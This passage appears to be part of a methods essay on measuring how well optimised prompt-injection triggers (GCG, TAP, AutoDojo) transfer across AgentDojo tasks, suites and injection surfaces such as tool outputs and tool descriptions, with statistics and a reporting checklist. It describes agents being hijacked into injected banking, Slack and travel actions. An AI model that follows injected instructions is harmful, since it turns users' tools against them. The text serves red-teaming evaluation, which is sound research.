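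With four suites, the experimenter can leave out each suite in turn and search on the other three. Running four independent searches each time makes 16 in total. At the running times that Hofer and colleagues report for universal triggers, the 16 searches would take about 38 hours for TAP and 350 hours for GCG on a single high-end GPU.

### Difficulty depends on the request and the surface

Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much the request leaves for outside content to decide. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no defence, their adapted injections gave these results in the banking suite:

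| Type of user request | Example of the type | User tasks | Task pairs | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action left open | Do everything on a to-do list | 1 | 9 | 66.7% |
| Action stated, details left open | Pay the bill in a file | 11 | 99 | 23.2% |
| Fully specified | Change the address to the one given | 4 | 36 | 13.9% |

The pattern is plausible, since an agent told to follow a to-do list may treat an extra item as part of the list. But the 66.7% comes from a single user task, on which six of nine injection tasks succeeded. Without that task, the spread shrinks from 53 percentage points to nine.

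The same order appears when Ma and colleagues combine three AgentDojo suites. A handwritten attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 87.5%, 63.9% and 43.3% of pairs for the three types. But Slack has no fully specified requests and Travel has none that leave the action open, so these figures partly reflect differences between the suites. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, requests that left the action open were the easiest to attack in the coding and shopping suites, but the daily-life suite showed no such order. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the agent makes much the same tool calls in that suite whatever the user asks.

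The suites contain different mixtures of requests, which affects held-out tests. Thirteen of Travel's 20 user tasks are fully specified, compared with four of Banking's 16 and none of Slack's 21, so holding out Travel changes the mixture of requests as well as the application. An experimenter can keep the mixture the same on both sides of the split or report the ASR for each type of request separately.

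Difficulty also depends on where the injected text appears. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* compared identical text in a tool's output and in the tool's description. Moving the text reversed which model had the higher attack success rate in 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%). Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 8.8% with tool outputs and 74.6% with tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. These differences are too large to treat the surface as a minor detail, although the study covers only two surfaces and mainly one family of injected texts.

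An experimenter should keep the surface (where the injection is placed) the same when testing new tasks, and test new surfaces separately. The choice of surface can also hide a generalisation gap. On GPT-5.4, injections in tool outputs never succeeded in any suite, whereas those in tool descriptions succeeded 18% to 41% of the time. A trigger that fails everywhere has a gap of zero, so the gap can't show whether it generalises.

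### A crossover

Even carefully matched tasks can differ in ways that nobody recorded. A crossover removes these differences by using each set of tasks once for training and once for testing. Divide the tasks into sets A and B, fit trigger A to set A and trigger B to set B, and test both triggers on both sets. Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | ASR on set A | ASR on set B |
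|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 40% | 20% |
| Trigger B | 30% | 28% |

Trigger A does 20 points better on set A, which it was fitted to, than on set B. Some of this generalisation gap must come from set A being easier rather than from overfitting. Trigger B was fitted to set B but also does better on set A, so its gap is −2 points.

Suppose that each ASR is the sum of the trigger's general strength, the ease of the task set ($e_A$ or $e_B$), and a bonus $\omega$ if the trigger was fitted to that set. A trigger's strength cancels when we subtract its score on one set from its score on the other, which leaves

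$$e_A - e_B + \omega = 20, \qquad e_B - e_A + \omega = -2.$$

Adding the two equations gives $2\omega = 18$, so the overlap effect is 9 points. Subtracting them shows that set A is 11 points easier. Difficulty therefore accounts for more than half of trigger A's gap.

The direct-instruction baseline corrects for difficulty less reliably than the crossover, which measures difficulty with the triggers themselves. If the plain instruction scores near zero on both sets, the baseline cannot show which set is easier for a trigger.

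The crossover calculation assumes that the effects add up. Four results are just enough to estimate the four unknowns, so none are left to check that assumption. Three sets of tasks and three triggers would give nine results for six unknowns, leaving three for the check. When success rates are close to 0% or 100%, the same calculation works better with the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, training on a set multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6 in the example. The two sets must also not share near-duplicates, or the crossover will underestimate the overlap effect.

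Meade and colleagues found that their suffixes did better on 25 unseen requests than on the 25 they were optimised on. A crossover might have explained this, because swapping the two sets would have shown how much of the difference came from the requests. Rotating the suites allows a similar comparison. Each suite is in the training set for three rotations and held out in the fourth, so the experimenter can test the triggers from all four rotations on the same new tasks from that suite and see how much training on it helped.

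### More trials cannot replace more tasks

In Hofer's design, four triggers, five user tasks and four injection tasks, with six trials of every combination, make 480 trials per suite. If the ASR is 20% and we treat the trials as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{480}} \approx 0.018,$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 24%. That would be right if we only cared about those particular triggers and tasks. But the question is usually how triggers from this kind of search perform on tasks of this kind, so the triggers, the user tasks and the injection tasks are all samples. Let $\sigma_T$, $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_I$ be the standard deviations of their effects on the ASR, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of whatever remains in a single trial. Then

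$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma_U^2}{5} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{480}}.$$

Suppose the first three are 0.15 each and the last is 0.4. These values are invented, but the differences between tasks described above suggest that 0.15 is not unreasonably high. The four terms are then 0.0056, 0.0045, 0.0056 and 0.0003, and the standard error is about 0.13, seven times the naive figure. A measured ASR of 20% would then be consistent with a true rate between zero and about 45%.

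Running ten times as many trials would lower the standard error only from 0.127 to 0.126. Using eight triggers, ten user tasks and eight injection tasks, with one trial of each combination, would lower it to 0.09 and take only 640 trials. The formula leaves out combinations that are unusually good or bad, such as a trigger that suits one injection task, and these would raise the error.

Comparisons on the same tasks are more precise, because an easy task raises both scores. With the same invented values, the trigger's gain over the plain instruction would have a standard error of about 0.085. Comparisons between different tasks lack this advantage. In Hofer's three training suites, the gap between the "both" and "neither" categories would have a standard error of about 0.12, so even a gap of 20 points could be due to chance.

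Experimenters can estimate these errors by resampling whole triggers and whole tasks, or with a regression that treats them as random samples. Either method is rough when there are only four or five of each. For each model, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* used three suites to decide whether tool outputs or tool descriptions were riskier, then tested the riskier surface on the fourth suite. This raised the measured ASR by 6.6 points compared with always testing tool outputs, and the gain was positive in all four suites. But the study's 6,830 attack attempts covered only 13 models, and resampling whole models gave a 95% interval of −1.5 to 18.2 points, which includes zero.

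### Choose the trigger before the final test

Suppose four triggers all have a true ASR of 20%, and an experimenter tests each one once on 20 independent tasks. The best of the four will score about 29% on average. Reporting that score as the held-out ASR would overstate the trigger's true ASR by about nine points. The experimenter should choose the trigger on validation tasks and save the held-out tasks for one final test. Reporting the average over all the triggers also avoids the problem, and it describes the search method better.

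AutoDojo keeps the version of each injection that hijacked the most user tasks during its search, so its ASRs are best read as success on training tasks. This suits its purpose of testing whether a defence can withstand an adaptive attacker, but it makes comparisons with other attacks harder to interpret. In one comparison, Ma and colleagues trained PISmith, a reinforcement-learning attacker, on Workspace and tested it on Banking, Slack and Travel, while AutoDojo searched directly on those three suites. AutoDojo did better against most defences, but some of its lead may come from having been optimised on the test tasks.

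How task pairs are selected can also distort results. To study cross-model transfer, Hofer and colleagues chose 20 task pairs on which GCG had already succeeded against Qwen3-4B. On these pairs, the universal triggers had an ASR of 47.5% on that model, compared with 24.1% on the full set. Their ASR fell to 36.0% on a larger Qwen model. Some of the original successes may have been lucky, as with the attacks collected in competitions, so part of this drop may be due to selection rather than a failure to transfer. Rerunning the same triggers on Qwen3-4B would show how large that part is.

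Experimenters should also fix the list of suites in advance. Ma and colleagues left out Workspace because, in preliminary tests, the agents completed neither the user task nor the injection task in 52.9% of cases. This was a sensible way to save computing, but the average over the remaining suites doesn't describe AgentDojo as a whole.

### Floors and ceilings

The attack success rate (ASR) of the instruction alone is the baseline for a trigger's held-out ASR. Putting random text around the instruction tests whether the trigger's wording matters at all. Hofer and colleagues included both controls, using as many random tokens as GCG was allowed.

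Random characters are a poor control for TAP's readable triggers because the two differ in many ways besides optimisation. A better control would be the attacker model's first draft, written before it receives any scores from the training tasks. Hofer and colleagues note that a generic claim of authority often worked against Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. If a first draft does as well on held-out tasks as the final trigger, the search added little, and the trigger's success comes from the attacker model's earlier training.

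An attack optimised for the held-out task itself provides an approximate ceiling. If the plain instruction scores 5%, the universal trigger 25% and the single-task attack 45%, the trigger achieves half of the possible gain. In general, this share is

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{universal}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{single-task}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}}.$$

The share is unstable when the single-task attack barely beats the plain instruction. It can also exceed 100%, as it did on Qwen3-4B, where universal TAP had an ASR of 45.2% across all 80 pairs, compared with 44.6% for single-task TAP.

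The quality of the search can change the conclusion. The 45.2% and 44.6% come from runs with GPT-5 as the attacker. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, the single-task ASR fell only to 36.6%, but the universal ASR fell to 10.7%. An experimenter who had used only GPT-5-mini might have concluded that universal triggers hardly exist for this model. Ideally, experimenters would try more than one attacker and give universal and single-task searches similar numbers of queries.

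### Coverage and learning curves

A report should give Success@N, the share of task pairs on which an attack succeeds at least once, beside the ASR. On GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues found almost the same ASR for universal TAP (4.7%) and single-task TAP (4.5%), but Success@N was 30.0% for universal TAP and about 14% for single-task TAP. The universal attacks succeeded on more pairs, but less reliably on each of those pairs.

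Papers also need to state how many trials a Success@N figure counts. With one trial for each of four triggers, the expected Success@4 cannot be more than four times the ASR, or 18.8% in the universal case. The reported 30.0% therefore almost certainly counts all 24 trials per pair.

A single training set cannot show whether more training tasks would help, and the theoretical bound is too loose to settle the question. Experimenters should therefore plot the ASR on training tasks and on held-out tasks against the number of training tasks. If the two curves approach each other as the held-out ASR rises, the triggers trained on fewer tasks were probably overfitted. If the held-out curve levels off well below the training curve, the held-out tasks may differ from the training tasks in a way that adding more tasks of the same kind cannot fix. Low scores on both curves suggest a weak search or a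 resistant model.

The choice of added tasks matters because eighteen pairs can come from nine user tasks and two injection tasks, or from three user tasks and six injection tasks, and the two sets provide different kinds of variety. Each point on the curve also needs several searches, because Huang's results were erratic with one search per size. Larger training sets take more computation per step, so a trigger for many tasks could do badly only because its search ended too soon. The experimenter should therefore report with the plot whether the searches had the same number of steps or the same total computation.

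### Models that may have seen the benchmark

AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained later models on its tasks, on published attacks against it, or on similar material. This could distort the results in either direction. A model trained on the user tasks may be better at using the tools, and so better at completing an injection task. A model trained to resist the standard injections may recognise their wording but remain vulnerable to other injections.

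A low ASR for a well-known attack could reflect either general resistance or familiarity with that attack. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard handwritten attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any added defence. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a separate program that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, stopped the same attack completely, but AutoDojo's injections got through 28.0% of the time. A system can therefore have an ASR of zero on a familiar attack and remain vulnerable to others, though these results don't show that anyone trained on the benchmark.

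The attacker model's training data may also cover the benchmark. If GPT-5's training data covered AgentDojo's Travel suite, then Travel is held out from TAP's search but not from the model that writes the triggers. GCG does not have this problem because it uses no attacker model.

The best way to avoid testing on familiar tasks is to write new ones after both models are released and keep them private until the test is over. An easier check is to rebuild some public tasks with new names, documents and tool descriptions, while keeping the same number of steps and leaving the same details unspecified. If scores for both the plain instruction and the trigger change a lot on the rebuilt tasks, familiarity with the originals is a likely cause, though rebuilding may also have changed the difficulty. Repeating the comparison on a model released before the benchmark would help to tell these causes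 apart.

### A reporting checklist

A report on how well a trigger generalises should state:

- the user tasks, injection tasks and suites used for training, validation and testing, and how the experimenter grouped near-duplicates;
- the ASR for each overlap category, with each suite held out in turn;
- the type of user request, the surface that carried the injection, and whether the agent can complete each injection task when a user asks for it;
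- the overlap effect from a crossover, alongside the raw generalisation gap;
- the number of triggers, user tasks and injection tasks, with confidence intervals that treat all three as samples;
- the rule for choosing triggers, and the results of all the searches, including those that failed;
- the scores of the plain instruction, random text and a single-task attack on the same held-out pairs;
- Success@N beside the ASR, with the number of trials per pair;
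- the held-out ASR for several sizes of training set;
- the release dates of the benchmark, the target model and any attacker model, with results on at least some private tasks.
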